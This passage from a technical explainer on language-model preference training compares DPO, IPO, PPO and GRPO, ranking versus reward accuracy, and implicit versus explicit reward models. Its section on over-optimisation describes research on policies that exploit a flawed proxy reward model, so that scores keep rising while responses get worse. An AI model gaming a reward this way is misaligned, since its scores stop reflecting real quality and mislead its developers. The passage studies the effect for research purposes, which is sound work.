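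Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing the margin too much damages writing ability that the model acquired in pretraining. Their experiments are compatible with this explanation but do not test it directly. Ranking accuracy and distance from the reference model both increase during training, and the distance alone might cause the decline. The evidence also comes from only one 2.8-billion-parameter model and one dataset. With 500 responses, each win rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

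Such a divergence can occur even without noise or overfitting. Zhang and Ranganath plotted DPO loss against win rate for many possible policies in settings where they knew the true preferences. In some cases, one policy had both a lower loss and a lower win rate than another.

### Offline policies that judge better and write worse

Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared offline and online training using the same preference labels. They used four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to stand in for human judges and used it to relabel all the pairs.

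The offline policy, a model with 770 million parameters, trained directly on the relabelled pairs. The online policy used a separate "proxy" preference model of the same size, which was first trained on those pairs. The policy then wrote two responses to each prompt, the proxy picked the better one, and the policy trained on the result.

Both policies used the same loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO). IPO is similar to DPO, but it pushes the difference between the two responses' log-ratios towards a fixed target, whereas DPO rewards any increase in that difference. Tang and colleagues chose IPO because it works both offline and online, unlike PPO, which needs fresh samples. Their experiment therefore tests the effect of online training rather than PPO itself.

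The golden model compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong baseline. In both online and offline training, win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning is unlikely to explain the online policies' advantage, because the researchers tried many settings for the offline policies but only one for the online ones.

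They then used the policies as judges. For responses y₁ and y₂, the score f is y₁'s implicit reward minus y₂'s, without the factor β. A positive score means the policy prefers y₁. On the relabelled pairs, the offline policies improved from chance to between 60% and 70% accuracy. The online policies, which wrote better responses, stayed at or slightly below 50%. Each measurement used only 256 pairs, so the margin of error was about six points, and the online policies were probably guessing rather than consistently choosing the wrong response.

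Tang and colleagues argue that this does not show that learning to judge makes a model write worse, because online training compares responses that keep changing with the policy and never aims at accuracy on a fixed set of pairs. Comparing only checkpoints from offline training is fairer. Among those, accuracy and win rate had little correlation, so improving a policy's accuracy on the dataset would probably not have made it write much better.

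A policy trained offline on better responses wrote only slightly better than the model it started from. A strong online policy had written both responses in every training pair, and the golden model had labelled them. Wider coverage of possible responses did not fully explain the advantage of online training. Larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between offline and online training only slowly, although the results on the chat dataset were less clear.

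The policies were also poor judges of their own writing. Neither the offline nor the online policies did significantly better than chance at telling which of two of their own samples the golden model would prefer. In theory, an optimal policy should do this perfectly. Let μ be the policy that wrote the training data, and p(y ≻ μ) the probability that response y beats a response from μ. With the usual β, the IPO optimum is

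π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(p(y ≻ μ)/β)

The score f for two responses then equals (p(y₁ ≻ μ) − p(y₂ ≻ μ)) / β. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the better response has the higher chance of beating μ, so f always has the right sign. The online policies wrote the best responses in the experiment but were still far from this optimum.

### Why the two accuracy results are compatible

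Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, whereas Tang and colleagues measured reward accuracy, and the two can disagree about the same pair.

If a pair has c = 10, the policy starts with m = −10. If training then raises m to −6, f is +4. The policy has moved towards the chosen response, so Tang and colleagues would count the pair as correct. But the policy is still about 400 times more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one, so Chen and colleagues would count it as wrong. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.513, but it would have to fall below 0.313 for Chen and colleagues to count the pair as correct.

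Offline training can therefore move probability in the right direction on 60% to 70% of pairs and still correct few of the wrong rankings. Chen and colleagues prove that even a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly if c is greater than the loss's fixed target.

Neither measure reliably predicted win rate, but the studies differ on whether accuracy is informative early in training. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy rose with win rate while the trained model was close to the reference model, whereas Tang and colleagues found little correlation across their offline checkpoints. The difference could come from the accuracy measure, the loss or the models. Recording both kinds of accuracy and win rate throughout the same runs could help settle this.

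### Evidence from newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fully repeated either experiment on newer models, but several have measured accuracy and output quality together while testing new training methods.

In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) made the measurements closest to Chen and colleagues'. They trained Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 base models, used each model's length-adjusted probabilities to rank five responses per prompt, and compared this ranking with a reward model's. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. For Qwen2.5-7B, DPO raised the correlation only from 0.439 to 0.448. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose from −0.043 to 0.042.

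Some of the newer methods did better. One method that Haldar and colleagues proposed ranked 70% of response pairs correctly with Qwen2.5-7B, while most of Chen and colleagues' models scored below 60%. Haldar and colleagues' test was probably easier, however, because they kept only prompts on which the reward model's scores were clearly separated, and one of the five responses came from a much weaker model.

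They also show that, for the raw ranking to be correct at the optimum of their loss, the gap between two responses' implicit rewards must be at least β times the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the worse response. This condition closely matches Theorem 4.1.

Ranking and writing were loosely related across four methods of training Qwen2.5-1.5B. The paper's best method for ranking ordered 56.6% of pairs correctly and won 70.1% of comparisons with the untrained model. Another of its methods ordered slightly fewer correctly, 55.4%, but won 81.2%. Two older methods did worse on both measures, with about 52% of pairs correct and win rates of 57% and 59%. The relationship may be loose partly because all four methods started from base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions.

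Deng and colleagues make the stronger claim that ranking accuracy is the "paramount determinant" of the success of DPO-style methods. They report that AMaPO improves both ranking accuracy and performance on other tasks, but a change to the loss could improve both without one causing the other.

A training method that improves accuracy more can improve writing less. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with several variants of DPO. Their own method, DPO-PoP, uses labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger, and trains the model to give the stronger one a larger margin.

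They chose the comparisons in two ways. Iterative sampling gives every preference in the dataset equal representation as the stronger one. Random sampling pairs preferences at random, so strong preferences get more of the training. A reward model judged the outputs against those of ordinary DPO:

| Training method | Reward accuracy | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | (baseline) |
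| DPO with a fixed margin | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| DPO with margins from quality scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| DPO weighted by quality scores | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative sampling | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| DPO-PoP, random sampling | 71.1% | 62.4% |

Iterative sampling raised reward accuracy by almost nine points over ordinary DPO, but random sampling produced the model that wrote the best responses, without raising accuracy. Chittepu and colleagues found that the iterative version classified more of the weak preferences correctly but fewer of the strong ones. Reward accuracy counts every pair equally, whether the chosen response is slightly better or much better, so a model can raise its accuracy by getting more close calls right while getting worse at avoiding plainly bad responses.

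They also randomized the labels that marked which preference was stronger. The iterative version's accuracy rose slightly, but its win rate fell. Its high accuracy may therefore come mostly from how often it trained on weak preferences, rather than from learning how strong they were.

On RewardBench, a separate test of judging, the random version scored 78.9% overall and the iterative version 76.7%. The random version also wrote better, so the apparent trade-off between judging and writing depends on which pairs make up the test.

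Developers face the same problem when choosing which version of a model to use. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for an AI agent on a benchmark that includes airline, retail and banking tasks. One configuration overfitted so badly that its banking score fell to 0.01. Whether the implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed positive was a better guide for choosing a checkpoint than reward accuracy or the size of the margin. A negative reward is a sign of likelihood displacement, which a growing margin can hide.

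## How a model can rank correctly and still be unable to generate

A model's implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one even if the model almost never writes a correct one. The implicit reward measures only the change in a response's probability, so a response that goes from one in a trillion to one in 45 million has a high reward even though users will almost never see it.

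Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that a DPO model can learn to rank responses correctly without learning to generate correct ones. They were investigating why implicit rewards often judge new responses less accurately than explicit reward models, even when both start from the same language model and use the same pairs and loss. One proposed explanation was the generation-verification gap: in some tasks, checking a response is simpler than producing a correct one. This explanation assumes that a DPO model must learn the harder skill to acquire the easier one, which seems plausible because raising a response's implicit reward means raising its probability, but the proof rules out that assumption.

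### A perfect judge that is almost never right

Suppose every response to a prompt is either correct or incorrect. Razin and colleagues call a reward r a verifier with margin δ if

r(x, correct response) ≥ r(x, incorrect response) + δ

for every prompt x and every such pair of responses. This is much stronger than perfect reward accuracy on a dataset, because it covers everything the model could possibly write. Their Theorem 1 states that an implicit reward can meet this condition even though

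policy's chance of a correct response ≤ reference model's chance × e^(δ/β)

The proof constructs such a policy by multiplying the reference probability of each correct response by e^(δ/β), leaving the incorrect ones unchanged, and dividing everything by the new total, Z(x). Every correct response then has an implicit reward of δ − β log Z(x) and every incorrect one has −β log Z(x), so the difference is exactly δ. Because Z(x) is greater than 1, dividing by it keeps the chance of a correct response below e^(δ/β) times its reference value, which gives the bound.

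With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference model is correct once in 10¹² attempts, the new policy is correct about twice in 10⁸. At a thousand samples per second, the average wait for a correct response would drop from about 32 years to 13 hours. The policy's reward accuracy is still 100% on any set that pairs a correct response with an incorrect one.

A corollary extends this to problems of growing size. Razin and colleagues call a generator efficient if its chance of being correct shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial in the length of the prompt. A generator whose chance halves with every item added to a puzzle is not efficient, and raising that chance by a factor of 22,000 offsets only about 14 added items. A verifier built from an inefficient generator can therefore remain an inefficient generator.

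The theorem proves that such a policy can exist, not that training usually produces one. The construction uses the full list of correct responses, which no training set contains, and the proof does not follow the steps of gradient training.

The size of the starting chance also matters a great deal. Any verifier with margin δ must multiply the odds of a correct response by at least e^(δ/β), since every correct response has to gain that much on every incorrect one. The constructed policy makes exactly this minimum change. With β = 0.1, the results are:

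| Reference model's chance of a correct response | Minimum chance for a verifier with margin 1 | Minimum chance for a verifier with margin 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000002% | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.96% | over 99.99% |

A model can therefore judge responses perfectly and still write very badly only if correct responses start out very rare and the margin is modest compared with β. In the bottom row, a model that judged all responses perfectly would have to write well. DPO training doesn't require perfect judgment over all responses, because a model can rank the pairs in its training data correctly without being able to verify responses at all.

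### The Hamiltonian cycle experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the idea with a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the edges that visits every vertex once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy because a route through ten vertices has only ten edges to look up. Finding a route is much harder in large graphs, and no method can do it in polynomial time for every graph unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

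Each prompt listed the ten vertices and all the edges of a graph. The researchers started each graph with a random Hamiltonian cycle, so that at least one existed, then added each remaining edge with a probability of 20%. The chosen response was an ordering of the vertices that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response was an ordering that did not. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 such pairs for 15 passes, with the implicit-reward loss and β = 0.01. They also trained an explicit reward model from the same starting point, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

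| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 1,000 training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on 200 held-out pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | (does not generate) | 0 |

They tested generation by sampling one response for each training and test prompt. None was a correct cycle, even for graphs whose solutions were in the training data. The pattern was similar with 8 or 12 vertices, with more or fewer edges, and with values of β from 0.005 to 0.1.

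The implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one on a task chosen for its generation-verification gap. This is strong evidence against the idea that an implicit reward has to learn to generate responses in order to judge them. Swamy and colleagues argue that such gaps explain why DPO's policies often write worse than those trained with reinforcement learning, but Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

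The models produced no correct answers in three runs of 1,200 samples each, so their success rate is unlikely to be much above one in 1,000. But training could have raised it from one in a million to one in 10,000, and the test would probably have missed the improvement.

Judging may also have been easier than the puzzle's name suggests. These graphs have about 17 of the 45 possible edges, so a random ordering would use about six missing edges. If the rejected responses were random orderings, the model could rank most pairs correctly by noticing only a few of those missing edges, but it would have to get all ten edges right to write a correct answer.

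### How far the result carries over to mathematics and chat

Pythia-1B was very poor at generating responses for this task. The training Razin and colleagues describe included no supervised practice in writing vertex orderings. Both responses in every pair were well-formed orderings, so the loss did not directly train the model to write well-formed orderings rather than other text. A simple program can check all 181,440 possible routes through ten vertices almost instantly, so the theoretical difficulty of large graphs does not explain the model's failure.

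Models trained for mathematics usually start from a much better position. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, fine-tuned four small models on worked solutions before any preference training. The models' accuracy ranged from 10.7% for Llama-3.2-1B to 60.8% for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 0.3% to 3.1% on the harder AIME problems. If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a problem, the theorem's bound doesn't prevent it from becoming a good generator. But a model that averages 0.3% may have almost no chance on many problems, and for those the Hamiltonian result is a better guide.

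Evidence that current models judge mathematics better than they write it is also harder to interpret. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult open-ended problems. They consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model that called every step correct would score the same on both measures, so only the amount by which the judging score exceeds the writing score is evidence of skill at judging.

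The theorem applies less well to chat, because many answers are acceptable and an instruction-tuned model usually writes one of them without further training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) argues that researchers use "generation-verification gap" for several different things, including people recognising a name they cannot recall and appreciating prose they could not write. The Hamiltonian experiment is direct evidence only about problems with a strict test of correctness. The closest cases in chat are probably requests with a requirement that the model almost never meets by chance.

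### Implicit and explicit rewards on new data

An implicit reward can judge well without generating, but it might not judge as well as an explicit reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

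On held-out pairs from the training dataset, neither kind of reward had an advantage: the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of them. The implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average there, and 7% less accurate at most.

Both kinds of reward lost far more than this when the data changed. Across the nine combinations of model and training set, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 63.5% for implicit rewards and from 76.6% to 66.3% for explicit ones. An explicit reward model would therefore have prevented only about a fifth of the implicit reward's decline.

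The implicit reward sometimes scored higher than the explicit model. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the implicit reward scored 60.1% on RewardBench and the explicit model scored 56.3%. When they trained it on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, the explicit model scored higher, with 69.4% against 63.8%.

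The gap also appears in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a newer test of whether a judge can recognize what kind of answer a user wants. Each task has four responses in different styles and a prompt written to suit just one of them, such as a request to explain armed robbery to teenagers. Zhou and Li compared two released Tulu 3 models with the same 8-billion-parameter base. The explicit reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, and the DPO model's implicit reward ranked 55.4% correctly. When choosing the best of four responses, they were right 39.3% and 31.1% of the time, respectively, compared with 25% for guessing. Their developers trained them separately, so differences in training data may account for some of the gap.

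### Why an implicit reward depends on particular words

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to how a training step on one pair changes the reward of a different response. To simplify the algebra, they hold fixed the internal vectors that the model computes from text and train only the layer that turns these vectors into rewards or token probabilities.

For an explicit reward model, the change in a new response's reward is proportional to

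h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

where h is the internal vector for a prompt and a whole response. These vectors tend to encode meaning. If the new response means much the same as the chosen one, its reward will usually rise, even if the two have no words in common.

With an implicit reward, the change in a new response's reward is a sum over pairs of token positions, one in the new response and one in a training response. Each term has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the two tokens. When the tokens are identical and the surrounding text is similar, a position in the chosen response raises the new response's reward. When the tokens differ, the effect can reverse, most likely if each token would have been a natural choice in the other's place. Synonyms often meet this condition, and giving one more probability leaves less for the other.

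An invented example with one-word answers shows the effect. We train for a single step on a preference for "Yes" over "No" as the answer to a prompt, then look at how the rewards of all four possible answers change. For the explicit model, suppose the internal vectors are single numbers that measure agreement: 1 for "Yes", 0.9 for "Sure", −1 for "No" and −0.9 for "Never". Each column of changes leaves out a positive constant.

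| Answer | Starting probability | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | 40% | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| Sure | 30% | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| No (rejected) | 20% | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Never | 10% | −0.2 | −1.8 |

The explicit model has learned to prefer "Sure" to "Never" without seeing either word in training. The implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Never" have fallen by the same amount, so the implicit model has not learned which is better.

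Theorem 2 of the paper proves this for all one-token responses. The implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50% on pairs of responses that never appeared in the training data, however long training runs. An explicit model can do much better if its internal vectors separate good responses from bad ones. The theorem holds these vectors fixed, but real training changes them, so in practice the implicit reward should tend to do worse on new responses rather than fail completely.

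### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

A small experiment with longer responses produced a more extreme result. Razin and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer replies that agreed with a statement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", over replies that disagreed, such as "My judgement: never". Both kinds of reward were 100% accurate on new statements with the same replies. When the researchers replaced the replies with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit rewards remained 100% accurate, while the implicit rewards dropped to about 2%.

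An accuracy of 2% means that the implicit reward was almost always higher for the disagreeing reply. A likely reason is that only rejected replies began with "My" in training, but all the agreeing replies did in the test. The experiment clearly shows that wording can override meaning, but with so few paraphrases, it is poor evidence of how often this happens.

The researchers then used real preference data and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the UltraFeedback test responses. The average accuracies were:

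| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
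| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

Explicit reward models did better on every version of UltraFeedback. Implicit rewards did as well or better on maths and code after chat training, and better on code after maths training. On RewardBench maths, the implicit reward led by 22 points after chat training but trailed by 47 after maths training. If the token account is right, explicit models should do better when the wording changes but the subject does not. The account does not explain why implicit rewards would do better on a new subject, a question Razin and colleagues leave open.

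The UltraFeedback results also support the account less directly than they seem to. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of reward by six to seven points, and translation lowered it more for the explicit models. But the implicit rewards were already more than ten points behind on the original test. Razin and colleagues reply that even ordinary test responses use different words from the training responses, though they resemble them in meaning. This is plausible, and it might also explain why Lin and colleagues found no such gap on familiar data, since they trained on far more pairs and a larger dataset covers more wordings.

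Further tests make some other explanations less likely. The gap remained when the researchers removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they had the explicit model average its internal vectors over the whole response. They also trained the same language models to give yes-or-no verdicts and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This judge scored 66.7% on the paraphrased responses, close to the explicit model's 68.7%. A language model can therefore judge unfamiliar wording fairly well through its ordinary token probabilities, provided they are the probabilities of a verdict rather than of the response itself.

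### What a weaker judge costs the writer

These differences in accuracy matter for generation when a developer uses the judge to label a model's new responses. Lin and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO. They first trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback. In each later round, the model wrote eight responses to every prompt, a judge scored them, and the best and worst became a preference pair for more DPO training. The judge was either an explicit reward model or the implicit reward of the first DPO model.

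The figures below are win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length:

| Judge | Before DPO | After DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

After the first DPO stage, the explicit judge added 3.8 points to the win rate and the implicit judge added 1.0. Only the judge differed between the two procedures, so this is better evidence that judging affects writing than a correlation across models. But it comes from one small model, and the researchers report no margin of error for the win rates.

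Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics and a way to improve the implicit reward. DPO's implicit reward was about as good as an explicit reward model at choosing among complete solutions from the model that had supplied its training data. But with three of the four models, it was worse at finding the faulty step in solutions with an unfamiliar format. Their method keeps the same log-ratio but trains it at every point in a solution to predict whether the final answer will be correct. With this change, the implicit reward was better than the explicit one at finding faulty steps for all four models.

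They then used these rewards in reinforcement learning, alongside an automatic check of the final answer. Adding DPO's implicit reward to the check raised average maths accuracy for two of the models and lowered it for the other two. Adding the improved reward raised accuracy for all four models, including Qwen3-0.6B, which rose from 14.5% to 16.3%.

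## How PPO alternates between generating and scoring

DPO uses the same response probabilities to judge responses and to write them, whereas PPO uses different networks for the two tasks. The judging networks determine which parts of the policy's generated text become more probable.

### One iteration of PPO

The standard setup that Lambert describes has four networks. Training updates the policy and the value network, while the reward model and the reference model stay frozen. The value network is another language model, which predicts at every token how much reward the rest of the response will bring. Developers often start it from a copy of the reward model.

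In each iteration, the policy writes a response to every prompt in a batch, and the reward model gives each finished response a single score, R. A program then applies the KL penalty token by token. The reward for token t is

r_t = −β log(π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t))

where y_<t stands for the tokens before it, and the last token also receives R. The average total reward over the policy's samples is the same objective that DPO starts from.

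R gives no information about which tokens earned it, so PPO uses the value network to divide the credit. If V_t is the network's prediction just before token t, then

δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

is how much the outlook improved when the policy wrote that token. The token's advantage adds up this change and the later ones, with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

The table below works through an invented three-token response with R = 1 and β = 0.1:

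| Token | Probability under policy | Probability under reference model | Reward | Value prediction before token | Advantage if λ = 0 | Advantage if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.10 | +0.43 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.069 | 0.4 | +0.43 | +0.53 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The policy is twice as likely as the reference model to write the second token, which lowers that token's reward by 0.1 × ln(2) = 0.069. But the value network's prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.9 after the token, so it still gets the most credit. Raising λ from 0 to 1 makes the credit depend less on the value network's predictions, which may be wrong, and more on what happened in this one sample, which is partly luck. A common choice is 0.95.

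The policy then takes a step that increases the average over all tokens of

min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t), where ρ_t = π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here π_old is the policy that generated the batch, and "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, raising the second token's probability from 0.4 improves the objective only until it reaches 0.48. If the advantage were negative, lowering the probability would help only until it reached 0.32. Clipping therefore limits how far one batch can move the policy, while the KL penalty limits the policy's total distance from the reference model.

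Developers usually take one to four such steps per batch. If they take only one, ρ is still 1 and clipping has no effect. The value network also trains on the batch, learning to predict the rewards that followed each token. The updated policy then generates a new batch.

In these steps, the reward model and the value network do the judging, and the result reaches the policy only as a number that scales the change in each token's probability. The policy never writes a verdict itself. This fits the results of Tang and colleagues, who used a different loss and found that online policies wrote better responses while judging pairs no better than chance.

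### Sampling the text that DPO leaves out

In the earlier A/B/C example, the 2% policy wrote the chosen response, A, 2% of the time and other text, C, 98% of the time, and the DPO loss had no term for C. If PPO took over from that policy, about 98 of every 100 samples would be C, and the reward model would score them all, adding the equation for C that the preference pair lacked. Suppose the reward model scores A at 0.53, B at 0 and C at 0.3, with β = 0.1. With the KL penalty included, the reward is 0.69 for A and 0.28 for C, and the policy's average is 0.29. The update therefore makes A more likely and C slightly less likely. At the optimum, the policy writes A 55% of the time and C 44%.

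### Over-optimising a flawed reward

The score for C might be wrong, because the reward model also learned only from comparisons between A and B. If it scored C at 0.8 instead of 0.3, the optimal policy would write A less than 1% of the time. In practice, C stands for a huge number of responses, and PPO makes the highest-scoring ones it finds more likely, including any that the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's scores keep rising but the responses get worse.

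Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran PPO against a proxy and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

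The gold score rose at first and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. It closely followed the formula

gold score = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL

The KL divergence here is between the trained policy and the initial one, and a and b are fitted constants. If the formula held that far, the gain would fall to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance at which it peaked. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the policy could move further from the initial one before its responses got worse. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A larger policy reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one.

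The fall requires an error in the reward model that isn't random, such as consistently overrating one type of response. With only random errors, the true reward would keep rising. Suppose the model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that the reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any gain in the score would be real, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the score but would not fall.

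The KL penalty did not prevent over-optimisation in this experiment. It acted like early stopping, in that the gold score at any given KL divergence was about the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings, and Lambert maintains that a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given KL divergence.

More preference data lets a policy move further safely, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

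σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.01, 300,000 comparisons support a K of about 8.7, and ten times as many support only about 11. Beyond that point, a larger K cannot raise the bound and risks over-optimisation.

The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison provides no information about responses outside it. Real reward models generalise to new responses, but the predicted pattern still fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model very well. Those experiments used best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, and a method that reweights the reference model's responses, but not PPO.

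DPO can have a similar problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, its win rate also rose and then fell as training continued.

### Methods between DPO and PPO

Several methods combine parts of PPO with a simpler update:

| Method | Who writes the training responses | Form of the judgment | Value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Any model or person, before training | Which of two responses is better | No |
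| Iterative DPO | The policy, at the start of each round | Which of two responses is better | No |
| Online DPO | The current policy | Which of two responses is better | No |
| GRPO | The current policy | A score relative to a group of responses | No |
| PPO | The current policy | A score, divided among the tokens | Yes |

**Online DPO**, like PPO, uses fresh samples and an outside judge. The current policy generates two responses, the judge picks the better one, and a gradient step on the DPO loss updates the policy. Online DPO doesn't use clipping, and the update doesn't depend on how much better the judge found the chosen response. The loss still compares only two responses, but text that the policy often generates will now appear in the pairs.

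**Iterative DPO** also alternates between generating and scoring, but in larger batches. The policy generates responses to many prompts, a reward model labels them, and the policy trains on the whole set before generating more, so by the end of a round it is learning from text that an earlier version generated. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) also makes the latest policy the new reference model after each round, so the penalty no longer keeps the final policy close to the original one.

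**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)**, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced, keeps the fresh samples, the scores and the clipped update. It also has a KL penalty, usually as a separate term in the loss. It drops the value network and instead has the policy write a group of responses to each prompt. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − average score in the group) / standard deviation of scores in the group

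Every token in the response gets this advantage. If one of eight answers to a maths problem is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If four are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all eight have the same score, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Without a value network, GRPO doesn't need memory for an extra model, but it also can't credit some parts of a response more than others.

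All the online methods depend on what the policy writes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of training methods, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, that online training has little to reinforce if good responses almost never appear in the samples. A response with a probability of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. Offline data can include that response from the start, which is one advantage of DPO and supervised fine-tuning.

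### Early comparisons of DPO and PPO

Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* described the evidence as inconclusive in late 2023, a few months after DPO appeared. DPO had produced a strong 70-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2. The developers of another open model, Starling, had seen no significant improvement from DPO, but the model they started from had already been trained on preferences with a different offline method. PPO did slightly better than DPO in Nvidia's experiments, but Nvidia used a higher learning rate for DPO than more successful projects had.

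Xu and colleagues tried to settle the question with a proof and experiments. They prove that any policy PPO can reach by exactly optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be reached this way. In their example, the data compare two responses, and there is a third that the reference model never writes, as in Song and colleagues' counterexample. A policy that writes the chosen response 10% of the time and the third response 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss, because it never writes the rejected one. PPO's KL penalty rules this policy out because the reference model never writes the third response.

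This difference can disappear if the reference model gives the unseen response even a tiny probability, as a real language model would. A reward model could then fit the pair perfectly and still give that response a very high score, and PPO's optimum could be the same bad policy. The experiments are therefore better evidence about real models than the theorem is.

In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some responses outside the data, but PPO kept their probabilities low. With Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's conversation data, and GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's responses won 42% of comparisons with DPO's, lost 30% and tied the rest. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, with 36% wins and 28% losses.

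The results on safety and programming were more varied:

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses (Llama 2 7B) | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness relative to a released model (Llama 2 7B) | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems (Code Llama 34B) | 38.6% | (not tested) | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Programming contest problems (Code Llama 34B) | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

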